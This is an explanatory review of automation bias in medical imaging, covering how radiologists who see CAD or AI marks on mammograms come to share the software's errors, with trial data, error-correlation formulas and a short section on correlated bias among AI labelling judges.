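# How seeing an AI's output makes human reviewers share the AI's errors

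## What reviewers of AI output do, and the terms used to study them

People who check an AI's work often see its answer before forming their own. When the answer is wrong, some of them repeat the mistake, and so they catch fewer errors than one would expect from their skill. Psychologists studying cockpit automation in the 1990s named this tendency automation bias. Researchers have since looked for it among radiologists, judges, caseworkers and people who label text.

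In a breast screening programme, for example, a radiologist opens the mammograms of a woman with no symptoms, which are X-ray images showing two views of each breast. Software has already searched the images and marked one spot in the left breast, where the radiologist sees what could be a harmless overlap of tissue. The right breast has a faint distortion that the software has not marked. The software may have marked harmless tissue, missed a cancer, or both, and the radiologist must decide whether to call the woman back for more tests.

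Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on medical images and leaves the decision to the reader, the radiologist who interprets the images. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) explains that CAD's designers intended it to help readers avoid missing a cancer and never to cause them to miss one. Newer systems go further and propose a grade or a probability of cancer, so the reader sees an opinion on every case.

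### Recall, sensitivity and specificity

A reader of screening mammograms mainly decides whether to recall each woman for follow-up tests. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 sets of mammograms from a screening service in north-east Scotland. Readers there recalled 4.4% of the women, and the service found 8.6 cancers per 1,000 women screened. Follow-up tests therefore confirmed no cancer in roughly four in five recalled women, and the great majority of the images a reader sees are normal.

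Two numbers describe a reader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom the reader does not recall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews MASAI, a large Swedish trial in which ordinary reading by two radiologists had a sensitivity of 73.8% and a specificity of 98.5%. Suppose 10,000 women are screened and 80 have cancer. At those rates, the readers would recall 59 of the 80 and miss 21, and they would also recall about 149 healthy women.

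Doctors find the 21 only later, some as interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, a Norwegian study, reports that when specialists go back to the earlier mammograms knowing that a cancer followed, they can see it in 20 to 25% of interval cases.

The rarity of cancer also affects how experiments are designed. At the Scottish rate, a radiologist would have to read almost 6,000 ordinary screens to see 50 cancers. Most experimenters therefore use an enriched test set, which has far more disease, or far more AI errors, than occur in practice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such software, accepts sets with extra disease. But its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) warns that enrichment will probably change how readers behave, and it advises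 software makers against choosing cases by how the software performed on them. Researchers studying what people do when the AI is wrong have little choice but to select cases that way.

Many experiments ask reviewers for a grade on BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's standard scale of suspicion, either alongside or instead of a yes or no. According to *Breast Imaging Reporting & Data System*, grade 1 in the fifth edition means negative, 2 benign, and 3 probably benign, with a chance of cancer below 2%. Grade 4 means suspicious, with a chance from 2% to 95%, and grade 5 means a chance of at least 95%. Grade 6 means a cancer already known, and 0 means the reader needs more images before judging. Moradi, Ganji and colleagues (2013), in *Performance of Double Reading Mammography in an Iranian Population*, counted 0, 4 and 5 as positive and 1, 2 and 3 as negative. Under this division,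 lowering a grade from 4 to 3 turns a positive reading into a negative one, so a slightly wrong grade from an AI can matter a lot. Grades also let researchers calculate sensitivity and specificity at every possible cut-off and combine them into one figure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for a reader who separates sick from healthy perfectly and 0.5 for one who guesses.

### Double reading and arbitration

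In the United States one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. The European standard is double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram and a third reader or a panel settles any disagreement, a step known as arbitration. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a Dutch study of 99,013 screens, the first radiologist recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second, who did not know the first one's opinion, recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not.

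Arbitration is meant to reduce that burden. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, followed 815 women in one UK unit whose two readers had disagreed. Arbitration led to the recall of 312 of them and the detection of 40 cancers.

This works best when the second opinion is independent, which it may not be in practice. In the Scottish service, the second reader can open the first reader's assessment and see who made it. De Vries and colleagues found that second readers agreed more with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less with those who had less. The evidence is indirect because the records did not show which second readers had looked at the first assessment, and the pairs that agreed most did not find measurably fewer cancers. Still, the pattern suggests that people rely on a respected colleague's opinion much as they may rely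 on a machine's.

### Where the terms come from

Automation bias is the tendency to act on a machine's suggestion, or its lack of one, despite contrary evidence the person could have used. According to Alberdi and colleagues, Kathleen Mosier and her co-workers first used the phrase to describe how pilots behaved in a simulated flight. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on her joint research programme with Mosier, divides the resulting errors into omission errors, in which a person misses something because the machine did not point it out, and commission errors, in which a person accepts something wrong because the machine suggested it. In the mammogram above, passing over the distortion in the right breast would be an omission error if the radiologist would have caught it without the software. Recalling the woman for the harmless spot on the left would be a commission error if the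 radiologist would not have done so without the software's mark. Some papers call roughly the same two errors undue reliance and undue compliance.

In the experiment behind these definitions, eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map and pressing buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though gauges they knew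 to be right showed otherwise, and only one student followed none.

Blind trust does not seem to explain this, because the students underrated the aid they followed. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Alberdi and colleagues also found that radiologists who said they mistrusted CAD could still make worse decisions with it on some cases. They object to words such as "complacency" for this reason, and because such words blame the person for what may be a fault of the tool. Their review includes another explanation, that operators know the aid is imperfect but rely on it anyway to save attention for other work. Skitka's experiment gives this explanation little support, because the aided students did no better on the joystick task and did not find the work easier.

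*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, defines automation bias as uncritical acceptance of automated output. It is safer to define the term by what people do than by their state of mind, because researchers can observe the acceptance but can only guess how uncritical it was. The review also describes the opposite problem, algorithmic aversion, in which people distrust and dismiss automated advice that would have helped them.

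Anchoring is when a person's judgment stays too close to the first value or opinion they saw. The idea is older and isn't specific to machines. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number that came up. Then they asked for an exact estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10, and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

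The wheel was random and everyone had seen it spin, so its number carried no information. An AI's grade does carry some, so its influence on the reader is harder to call a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman also showed that people anchor on their own unfinished work. They gave students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the sequence start at 1 and 2,250 among those who saw it start at 8. The correct answer is 40,320. A radiologist who writes down a grade before seeing the AI's may likewise stay too close to that first grade. Hiding the AI's answer for a while therefore changes which anchor comes first, and it may lead the radiologist to disregard good advice.

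### Four ways to arrange the reading

Experiments and hospitals arrange the meeting of person and machine in four main ways.

- Unaided reading: the person judges the case without any AI output.
- Concurrent reading: the AI's output is on screen while the person judges. Some papers call this one-step reading.
- Two-step reading: the person records a judgment, then sees the AI's output and may revise. Other names are sequential reading and second-reader mode.
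- Blinded reading: the person's judgment is final before anyone compares it with the AI's, which the person never sees while judging. Cases on which the two disagree can then go to arbitration.

Two-step reading procedures have different rules about revising the first decision. In the CAD procedure that Alberdi and colleagues studied, a reader who had decided to recall a woman was not supposed to withdraw the recall after seeing the software's marks. In principle, this rule keeps readers from dropping a recall because the software marked nothing, but a reader in doubt can put off deciding until the marks appear.

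The published names for these designs are misleading, and "independent" is the most misleading. Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, tested ultrasound software in two workflows. They called two-step reading "sequential" and concurrent reading, in which the images and the software's score appeared together, "independent". The name presumably reflects that the aided reading took place in a separate session, after a gap of four weeks. *Low-dose computed tomography lung cancer screening*, a review, uses "independent" for the radiologist's first look before any AI output appears, which is nearly the opposite. In Norwegian breast screening, "independent double reading" means that two radiologists read separately, without software.

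"Sequential" has a more consistent meaning but can still mislead. The FDA uses it when the software's output appears immediately after an ordinary reading, often in the same session. But two radiologists who read one after the other are also reading sequentially, and the second may or may not see the first one's opinion. "Second reader" can mean software in a paper on CAD and a human colleague in a paper on screening. "Blinded" can mislead too. De Vries and colleagues describe the Scottish second reader as "initially blinded", although that reader can look up the first opinion at any time. The safe course with any study is to check what was on the screen when the person committed to an answer, and whether the person could change it afterwards.

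### Why following advice can be right

A reader is often right to defer to a better-informed source. Suppose that on 100 mammograms a radiologist and a program disagree about whether to recall the patient, and the program is right on 70 of them. If the radiologist always keeps to her own judgment, she makes 70 errors. If she always defers to the program, she makes 30, but these are all the program's errors, so her review no longer serves as a check on it.

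In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students with an automated aid averaged 88.67 correct responses over 100 events, against 83.68 for students without one. The unaided students did better on the 12 events where the aid failed, and the article presents them as the better performers. The aided students averaged about 11 errors, more than half of them on those 12 events. Which group does better overall depends on how often the aid fails, and the experimenters had fixed that in advance.

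The students had gauges that were never wrong, so following the aid when it contradicted them was plainly a mistake. A radiologist's own reading can be wrong, and she has no such gauge to check it against. In the MASAI trial, the AI-supported arm reached a sensitivity of 80.5% at the same specificity as ordinary double reading, so she should give weight to advice from a good system. Sánchez suggests that a well-calibrated clinician forms a view first, treats the system's output as one piece of evidence and looks into any disagreement, but he offers this as a concept and does not claim to have measured it.

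When a radiologist makes the same error as the software, her agreement with it doesn't show whether she could have read the image correctly on her own. Some mammograms are too hard for anyone to read correctly. ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025), the American College of Radiology's checklist, notes that the densest class of breast tissue lowers the sensitivity of mammography. A radiologist and a program would miss some of the same cancers in such breasts even if neither saw the other's answers. To find out how much of a shared error comes from seeing the AI's answer, a researcher has to know how readers interpret the same images without it.

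## How to tell whether the human check is independent

Suppose a screening programme recalls a woman whenever either the AI or the radiologist flags her mammogram. The programme then misses a cancer only when both of them miss it, and the chance of that is:

P(both fail) = P(AI fails) × P(human fails, given that the AI fails)

The last term is the human's failure rate on the AI's failures alone, and it takes a special study to measure. The human's failure rate over all cases is much easier to find, so people are tempted to use it instead. Doing so leaves out a term:

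P(both fail) = P(AI fails) × P(human fails) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the AI and the human reviewer tend to fail on the same cases and negative when they tend to fail on different ones. Multiplying their individual failure rates gives the rate at which both fail only when the covariance is zero.

People still multiply error rates as if the errors were independent. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a method for transcribing historical documents in which two AI models read each field and people check only the fields where the models disagree. The models' error rates are about 8.7% and 4.4%, and the paper multiplies them to estimate that fewer than 1 in 250 of the fields on which the models agree will be wrong. The method pairs two different kinds of model so that their errors will differ, but the calculation assumes that the errors are fully independent. Without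 that assumption, the two rates guarantee only that the models are both wrong on at most 4.4% of fields, which is over ten times the product. Independence is even less plausible between a person and an AI if the person can see the AI's answer.

### Shared difficulty and influence

The covariance can be positive for two reasons, and an invented example shows the difference. In a test set of 1,000 cancers, the AI misses 100 and a radiologist working alone misses 150.

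| Situation (invented numbers) | Cancers both miss | Radiologist's miss rate on the AI's 100 misses |
|---|---|---|
| The two fail independently | 15 | 15% |
| Some cancers are hard for both, and the AI's output is hidden | 40 | 40% |
| The same cancers, with the AI's output on screen | 65 | 65% |

If the failures were independent, the radiologist would miss 15% of the AI's misses, just as she misses 15% of all the cancers. But some tumours are faint or lie in dense tissue, and she misses 40 of the AI's 100 without having seen its output. The covariance is 40 in 1,000 minus 15 in 1,000, or 2.5 percentage points, and all of it is shared difficulty. When the AI's output is on her screen and marks nothing on these 100 mammograms, she misses 65. The additional 25 are due to influence:

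influence = P(human fails, given that the AI fails and its output is shown) − P(human fails, given that the AI fails and its output is hidden)

Both terms must refer to the same cases. Here the influence is 65% − 40%, or 25 percentage points. For healthy women whom the AI wrongly flags, the same subtraction gives the extra share whom the radiologist recalls when she sees the AI's output.

Hiding the AI's output would remove its influence on the radiologist, but both would still miss the same 40 cancers. Reducing that number would take a better radiologist or an AI that misses different cancers.

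A study in which every reader sees the AI's output can count the 65 cancers that both the AI and the readers missed, but it can't show whether the AI caused the readers to miss them. The readers might have missed 65 without the AI, in which case it did no harm, or they might have missed only 15. Comparing how often readers miss the cancers the AI finds with how often they miss the ones it doesn't find won't settle this, because the cancers the AI finds are easier to detect. In the example, the radiologist working alone misses about 12% of the cancers the AI finds (110 of 900) and 40% of those it misses, a gap of 28 points without any influence from the AI.

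*The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) describes work at City University London in which readers using CAD did badly on a set of mammograms with many cancers the software had missed. The researchers could not interpret this result until they had shown the same mammograms to readers without CAD.

### Shared errors in a UK trial of CAD

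In a trial for the UK's Health Technology Assessment programme, fifty readers each judged 180 sets of mammograms, 60 with cancer and 120 without, once with CAD marks and once without, in random order. The marks made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity on average. Alberdi and colleagues then reanalysed the data to find out what produced that average result.

Without CAD, the readers made 2,994 decisions about cancers and got 741 of them wrong, a miss rate of 24.7%. Of those errors, 314 were on cancers that CAD had marked correctly and 427 were on cancers that CAD had also missed. The readers had not seen CAD's marks, but their errors were strongly correlated with CAD's because some cancers were hard for both. The same was true of the healthy cases.

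The 314 errors limit how much CAD could have helped these readers. If they had recalled every cancer it marked correctly, and still recalled every cancer they found without it, their miss rate would have dropped by 10.5 points, to 14.3%. An earlier American study estimated a potential gain of about 16 points. In the trial, readers using CAD made only 18 more correct decisions out of nearly 3,000. When CAD had marked the cancer correctly, they improved on their unaided decision 147 times and did worse 113 times. When CAD had missed the cancer, they improved 73 times and did worse 89 times.

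A reader can change a decision without being influenced by CAD. On 113 occasions a reader who had found a cancer unaided missed it when the printout marked it correctly, and much of that must be the ordinary inconsistency of people who read the same image twice. Better evidence of influence is that the odds that a changed decision was a change for the worse were 1.22 when CAD was wrong and 0.77 when it was right. According to the researchers' test, chance would produce this difference about 3% of the time. That figure is probably too low, because the test treats every decision as independent, although the same 50 readers made them all about the same 60 cancers. On the cancers CAD missed, readers' miss rates with and without it did not differ significantly, but the trial had too few of these cancers to measure the influence well.

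The reanalysis also measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it. Cancers that were fairly easy without CAD tended to become easier with it, and difficult ones harder, with the turning point where about 60% of readers missed the cancer unaided. Chance would tend to produce the reverse, because cases that look unusually hard in one round of reading usually look more ordinary in the next. The pattern fits a combination of shared difficulty and CAD's influence on readers, because CAD's errors fell mostly on the hard cancers, where readers were least sure of their own view.

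In a later handbook chapter in *Computer Aided Detection*, the same group, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describe how they used the paper reports to find which spot had worried each reader. About 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer were based on a harmless feature elsewhere in the image, and the share was about the same with and without CAD. A study that records only whether the reader recalled the woman counts these recalls as successes, so it undercounts the cases in which both the reader and the software missed the cancer.

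### When showing the answer helps overall

An influence of 25 points sounds like a reason to hide the AI's output, but the output also helps readers on the cases the AI gets right. Let e be the AI's error rate. Suppose that showing its answer raises the human's accuracy by g on the cases where the AI is right and lowers it by l on the cases where it is wrong, both compared with unaided reading of the same cases. The overall change in accuracy is:

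(1 − e) × g − e × l

The expected net gain is positive only when the AI's error rate e is below g/(g + l), where g is the gain when the AI is right and l is the loss when it is wrong. With g = 0.05 and l = 0.30, the break-even error rate is 0.05/0.35, or about 14%. A loss six times the size of the gain is therefore worth accepting if the AI is right nine times out of ten, because the gains come nine times as often as the losses.

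In the invented example, l is 0.25. If g is again 0.05, the break-even rate is about 17%, and the AI's error rate of 10% is below it. When the radiologist sees the AI's output, she finds 45 more of the 900 cancers the AI detects but 25 fewer of the 100 it misses, so her total misses fall from 150 to 130. But she is a worse check on the AI, because she catches only 35 of its 100 misses instead of the 60 she would have caught on her own. If the programme instead hid the output from her and recalled every woman that either she or the AI flagged, it would miss only 40 cancers but raise more false alarms.

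The break-even rate has to be worked out separately for cancers and healthy cases, because e is the share of cancers the AI misses in the first calculation and the share of healthy women it wrongly flags in the second, which can be far higher. In one study, the CAD tool from the UK trial averaged about two marks per case. Alberdi and colleagues counted any mark on a healthy case as an error, and by that standard the tool was wrong on most healthy women. Readers can tolerate this only because they dismiss most of the marks, which keeps l small. Combining the two results requires a judgment about how many false recalls are worth one extra cancer found.

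The values of g and l also vary between people. The handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues reports that CAD mainly helped the less sensitive readers, on the easier cancers, and mainly harmed the most sensitive readers, on the difficult cancers. The less sensitive readers would have missed the difficult cancers anyway, so CAD could do little harm there. The same software can therefore help one radiologist and harm another, and an average over both can hide this.

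### The City University models

The reliability researchers Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi had already worked out much of this theoretically in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (2003). They treated a radiologist and her CAD tool as engineers treat two components that back each other up. They considered only women with cancer, so a failure always meant that the reader did not recall one of them.

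Their "parallel detection" model follows CAD's intended use, which is two-step reading. The reader searches the image alone, then looks at the marks, and then classifies every feature that either of them noticed. The model has three parameters: the chance m that CAD fails to mark the cancer, the chance h that the reader fails to notice it, and the chance c that the reader notices it, or sees it marked, and wrongly judges it harmless. If these failures are independent, the chance of a missed cancer is:

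m × h + (1 − m × h) × c

CAD can reduce only the errors that come from not noticing a tumour. It doesn't help a reader who sees the tumour but misjudges it, however good the CAD system is.

The researchers doubted that the model fitted real readers. They expected m and h to be correlated across cases, which would add a covariance term to m × h. They also saw no way to observe where noticing ends and classifying begins, and suspected that readers judge a feature differently when CAD has marked it.

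Their second model drops these assumptions. They called it "sequential" because information passes from the machine to the reader, but it describes concurrent reading. It sorts cancers into classes, such as easy and difficult, and needs four numbers for each class: how common the class is, how often CAD misses cancers in it, how often the reader misses those that CAD marked, and how often the reader misses those that CAD did not mark. The researchers illustrated the model with made-up values that they considered realistic in scale.

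| Illustrative values | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in ordinary screening | 90% | 10% |
| CAD misses the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses it when CAD has marked it | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses it when CAD has not | 18% | 90% |
| Reader's resulting miss rate | 14.3% | 60.5% |

The reader misses 18.9% of all cancers. If the designers make CAD ten times less likely to miss an easy cancer, the reader's overall miss rate drops only to 18.7%, even though nine-tenths of cancers are easy. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers the overall rate to 17.1%. It helps more because CAD's success or failure changes the reader's miss rate by 50 percentage points on difficult cancers, but by only 4 on easy ones.

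With these numbers, a perfect CAD tool would still leave a miss rate of 16.6%, because the reader misses that share of the cancers CAD has marked. Strigini and colleagues point out that improving the machine cannot bring the miss rate below this level unless the reader changes too.

Average rates are also misleading in this model. CAD misses 10.4% of all cancers, and its failures raise the reader's miss rate by an average of 8.6 points. Combining those averages with the floor gives an overall miss rate of 17.5%, which is 1.4 points too low. The shortfall is another covariance: CAD fails most often on the cancers where its failure raises the reader's miss rate most. The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of cases. In a trial where 20% of the cancers were difficult, the same reader with the same software would miss 23.5%, so researchers have to reweight the classes before applying a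 trial's result to ordinary screening.

The gap between the reader's miss rates with and without a correct mark does not necessarily measure CAD's influence on the reader. The researchers first called it an "importance index", a measure of how much CAD's output matters to the reader, but later recommended the more cautious name "coherence index". If a class contains some easy cancers that both the reader and CAD find and some hard ones that both miss, the gap will be large even if the reader ignores CAD. A gap of zero does not prove that CAD has no effect either, since a reader who distrusts the marks may still find them distracting. Determining CAD's effect requires unaided readings of the same cases for comparison.

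Another limit is that readers may behave differently when the software changes, for example by looking less carefully once they think CAD has improved. The researchers expected this effect to be small for missed cancers, because cancers are so rare in screening, and cancers that CAD misses even rarer, that a reader would hardly notice a change in how often CAD misses one. That rarity also gives readers little chance to learn when CAD is likely to be wrong.

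Under this model, software helps readers more if it is strong where they are weak, even if it scores no better on its own. Alberdi and colleagues suggested tuning CAD to be more sensitive to the kinds of cancer that readers tend to miss, perhaps separately for each reader, though they did not know how much this would help. The general point goes back at least to 1985, when Sorkin and Woods showed that, for people monitoring a display with a computer's help, the setting that works best for the computer alone is not always best for the pair.

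### Shared bias in data labelling

The same problem arises when people and AI models label data, for example by deciding which of two chatbot answers is better. To be sure of a label, a company may ask for a second or third review and accept the label if the reviewers agree. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study what happens when the reviewers share a bias, such as a preference for the longer answer. Reviewers in their set-up need not see the earlier verdicts, so they can agree on a wrong label without influencing one another.

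The paper's model gives each label two hidden properties: whether it is correct, and whether a shared bias is affecting its reviews. The log-odds that a reviewer approves the label are w if it is correct and −w if it is wrong, and a bias in the label's favour adds d. Log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance of approval, so if the label is wrong and d is larger than w, most reviews will approve it. Anyone who treats the reviews as independent will then grow more confident in the wrong label as reviews accumulate, and the paper proves that this confidence approaches 100%.

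Knowing that reviewers may be biased does not always make it possible to tell whether a label is correct. Suppose the log-odds that a reviewer approves a label are w = 1 if it is correct and −w if it is wrong, and that bias adds d = 2 to the log-odds for a label it favours. Reviewers then approve a correct label without bias about 73% of the time, and a wrong label that the bias favours at the same rate, so more reviews cannot distinguish the two cases. If the label started with a 70% chance of being correct, and there was a 25% chance of bias, a careful reasoner's confidence in it would level off at 87.5%. A different kind of evidence can help, such as a fresh label from a source less exposed to the bias, or an expert's ruling. JABER is a procedure for deciding when that evidence is worth collecting.

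JABER's measured benefits are modest. Yang and colleagues tested it on 40 factual claims, giving the AI reviewers a background note that could be misleading. JABER ended with no wrong labels, and a method that ignored the bias ended with one. A simpler method, which tracked the bias but not its connection with correctness, also ended with none and cost less than 3% more than JABER.

Excess joint error is a more useful measure here. It is how often two judges are both wrong minus the product of their separate error rates, which is the same covariance described at the start of this section. On 98 pairs of answers from the adversarial part of a public test of AI judges, it was 5.3 percentage points higher for models from the same family than for models from different families (95% interval 2.6 to 8.0). On the same test, follow-up judges backed the first model's choice 68.8% of the time when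 it was right and 68.5% when it was wrong, so their agreement carried almost no information about whether the choice was right. Only 18 of the first choices were wrong, so the second figure is rough.

These measurements compare AI models with one another, and a person might share more or fewer of an AI's errors than another model does. The same subtraction works for a person and an AI, provided the person judged the cases without seeing the AI's answers. In the invented example, it gives an excess of 2.5 points when the AI's output is hidden. When the output is on screen, the radiologist misses 130 of the 1,000 cancers, the AI also misses 65 of those 130, and the excess rises to 5.2 points.

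## When the AI misses something

When software misses a cancer, the reader sees a mammogram with no marks or with marks only in the wrong places. She may find nothing obvious herself, or something faint that could be a tumour or a harmless overlap of tissue. Because she knows that the software marks most cancers, she takes the missing mark as a sign that the breast is healthy. She then stops searching sooner than she would have alone, or decides that the faint sign is harmless, and does not recall the woman. This is an omission error if she would have recalled the woman without the software.

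It is reasonable to treat a missing mark as evidence, but it is easy to give it too much weight. Suppose, to invent an example, that the software marks 90% of cancers and leaves 90% of healthy women's mammograms unmarked. The reader sees a distortion that she thinks has a 30% chance of being cancer, and the software has not marked it. Going by the software's average figures, the chance of cancer is now:

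(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 5%

But software misses faint tumours more often than obvious ones. If it misses 40% of the cancers that look like this one, the 0.10 becomes 0.40 and the chance of cancer is 16%. About one in five women recalled in the Scottish service had cancer, so 16% is not far below the average for that group. A reader who relies on the software's overall accuracy will be too reassured about the images that are hardest to read, and she is unlikely to know how often the software misses a particular kind of tumour.

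### Early evidence from CAD

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues believed their 2004 paper, *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, was the first to report automation bias among readers using CAD. The UK trial described earlier had included too few cancers that CAD missed, so they put together a new set of 60 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. CAD had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, leaving nine of those mammograms unmarked and marking only the wrong places on the other 11.

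Twenty readers from the trial judged this set with CAD's marks on a printout. The researchers asked them to examine the films in the usual way before looking at the marks, but nobody recorded a first judgment, so the procedure was closer to concurrent reading than to two-step reading. The researchers did not warn them that CAD would do much worse than before.

These readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% for readers using CAD in the trial. The cancers might have been harder to detect, so the researchers gave the same mammograms to 19 other readers without CAD, who recalled 68%.

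| Mammograms | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers that CAD marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

On average, readers without CAD failed to recall about 43% of the 20 cancers that CAD missed, and readers with CAD failed to recall about 61%. Many of these cancers were hard for everyone, since readers without CAD missed only 10% of the cancers that CAD marked correctly. The 18-point difference between readers with and without CAD is an estimate of CAD's influence.

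Six senior readers looked at the cancers again, knowing where each tumour was, and the researchers concluded from the readers' comments that six of the 30 probably could not be detected on a mammogram. With those six excluded, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it. On the unmarked cancers, it was 33% with CAD and 54% without it.

A bigger weakness of the comparison is that the two groups may have differed in how willing they were to recall anyone. The researchers could not assign readers at random, because they decided to run the session without CAD only after seeing the results of the session with it. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. The readers with CAD did worse even on the cancers CAD had marked correctly, where it should have helped, and they recalled fewer healthy women.

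If readers with CAD had half the odds of readers without it of recalling any given woman, whatever CAD had marked, the 90% in the table would fall to about 82% and the 66% to about 49%, and false recalls would fall to about the level seen with CAD. All of these are close to the observed figures. On the nine unmarked cancers, however, halving the odds gives about 30%, and the readers with CAD recalled only 21%. This rough calculation suggests that much of the gap could come from a general reluctance to recall, which CAD may or may not have caused, and that the missing marks account for a smaller part.

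The readers had good reason to trust a blank printout. In each of the trial's sets of 60 cases, CAD had left one or two cancers and between six and 11 healthy cases unmarked. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Some readers did not notice the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought CAD had missed the same share of cancers as in the trial. Five found its marks more useful than before because they thought fewer were distracting.

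Alberdi and colleagues considered two explanations for what the readers did. The readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no marks, and so never noticed the tumour. Or they may have noticed it, been unsure, and taken the missing mark as a reason to dismiss it. That would mean they were using CAD to judge suspicious spots as well as to find them, which its designers had not intended.

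Data from the earlier trial somewhat support the second explanation. When readers working without CAD were unsure about a healthy woman, they tended to move towards the correct decision not to recall her once they saw the same case with CAD. The researchers suspected that the absence of CAD marks had reassured them. The same reassurance would be harmful if the woman had cancer. The explanation matters because making readers search the whole image first will not help if they find the tumour and then dismiss it when CAD has not marked it.

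### Eye movements on cancers the AI missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues), published in full in the journal *Radiology* in July 2026, reports a newer experiment with a commercial AI system. Ten readers from the National Health Service (NHS) breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they judged the same 60 with the AI's marks on screen. A camera tracked their eyes in both rounds. The AI scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored at least 10.

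The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity dropped from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found ten of the 14 alone and only five or six with AI. *AI bias may impair accuracy*, a news item from the Radiological Society of North America, reports a drop of similar size in experienced radiologists' accuracy, from 82% to 45.5%, when an AI suggested the wrong BI-RADS grade.

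By these figures, of every 100 cancers the AI misses, readers would miss about 29 unaided and about 61 with the AI's output on screen, an influence of 32 percentage points. If the AI misses 10% of all cancers, the formula for joint failure shows the share that both miss rising from 2.9% to 6.1%. These are rough estimates because the study gives medians across ten readers and the formula requires averages.

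Surprisingly, median specificity on the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, meaning a typical reader cleared five or six of these women instead of three. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, where the AI had marked two regions with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Without AI, six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman because of something they saw in the images, but only two did with it.

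The low scores may have reassured the readers. A reader worried about a spot who sees the AI score it 35 out of 100 could reasonably worry less, even though the study counts the mark as a false alarm. The researchers instead interpret the result as a sign that experienced readers can dismiss false marks.

Both results would also follow if the readers had become less willing to recall anyone by the second round. All ten read without AI first, so the AI's effect is mixed with the effect of reading the set a second time. Unlike the readers in the 2004 study, they were compared with themselves, which rules out differences between groups but not a change over time. By the same kind of rough calculation, sensitivity would have dropped to about 51% if the readers' odds of recalling the women with missed cancers had fallen only as much as their odds of recalling the wrongly marked healthy women.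 It actually dropped to 39%, so a general reluctance to recall would explain much of the loss but not all. Having half the readers start with AI would have shown how much of the change was due to the order.

The numbers are also small. With 14 cancers, one more or one fewer correct decision changes a reader's sensitivity by seven percentage points. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) lists other limitations the researchers acknowledged, including that they tested one company's software and that the readers had little experience working with AI.

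The enriched test set could have raised or lowered the result. The AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, and readers who noticed how often it was wrong might have trusted it less than they would in a clinic. But two-thirds of the women in the set had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard Medical School, as saying that readers miss more when disease is rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a paper on that tendency, cites experiments by Kunar and colleagues in which accurate CAD reduced it but inaccurate CAD increased the rate of missed cancers. The 32-point influence may not apply to ordinary screening.

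Because cancer is rare, readers already have trouble noticing an AI's misses. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, writes that readers who are used to an AI performing well may also not notice when an update to the AI or the mammography machine makes the AI perform worse. She recommends that each institution regularly test its system on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

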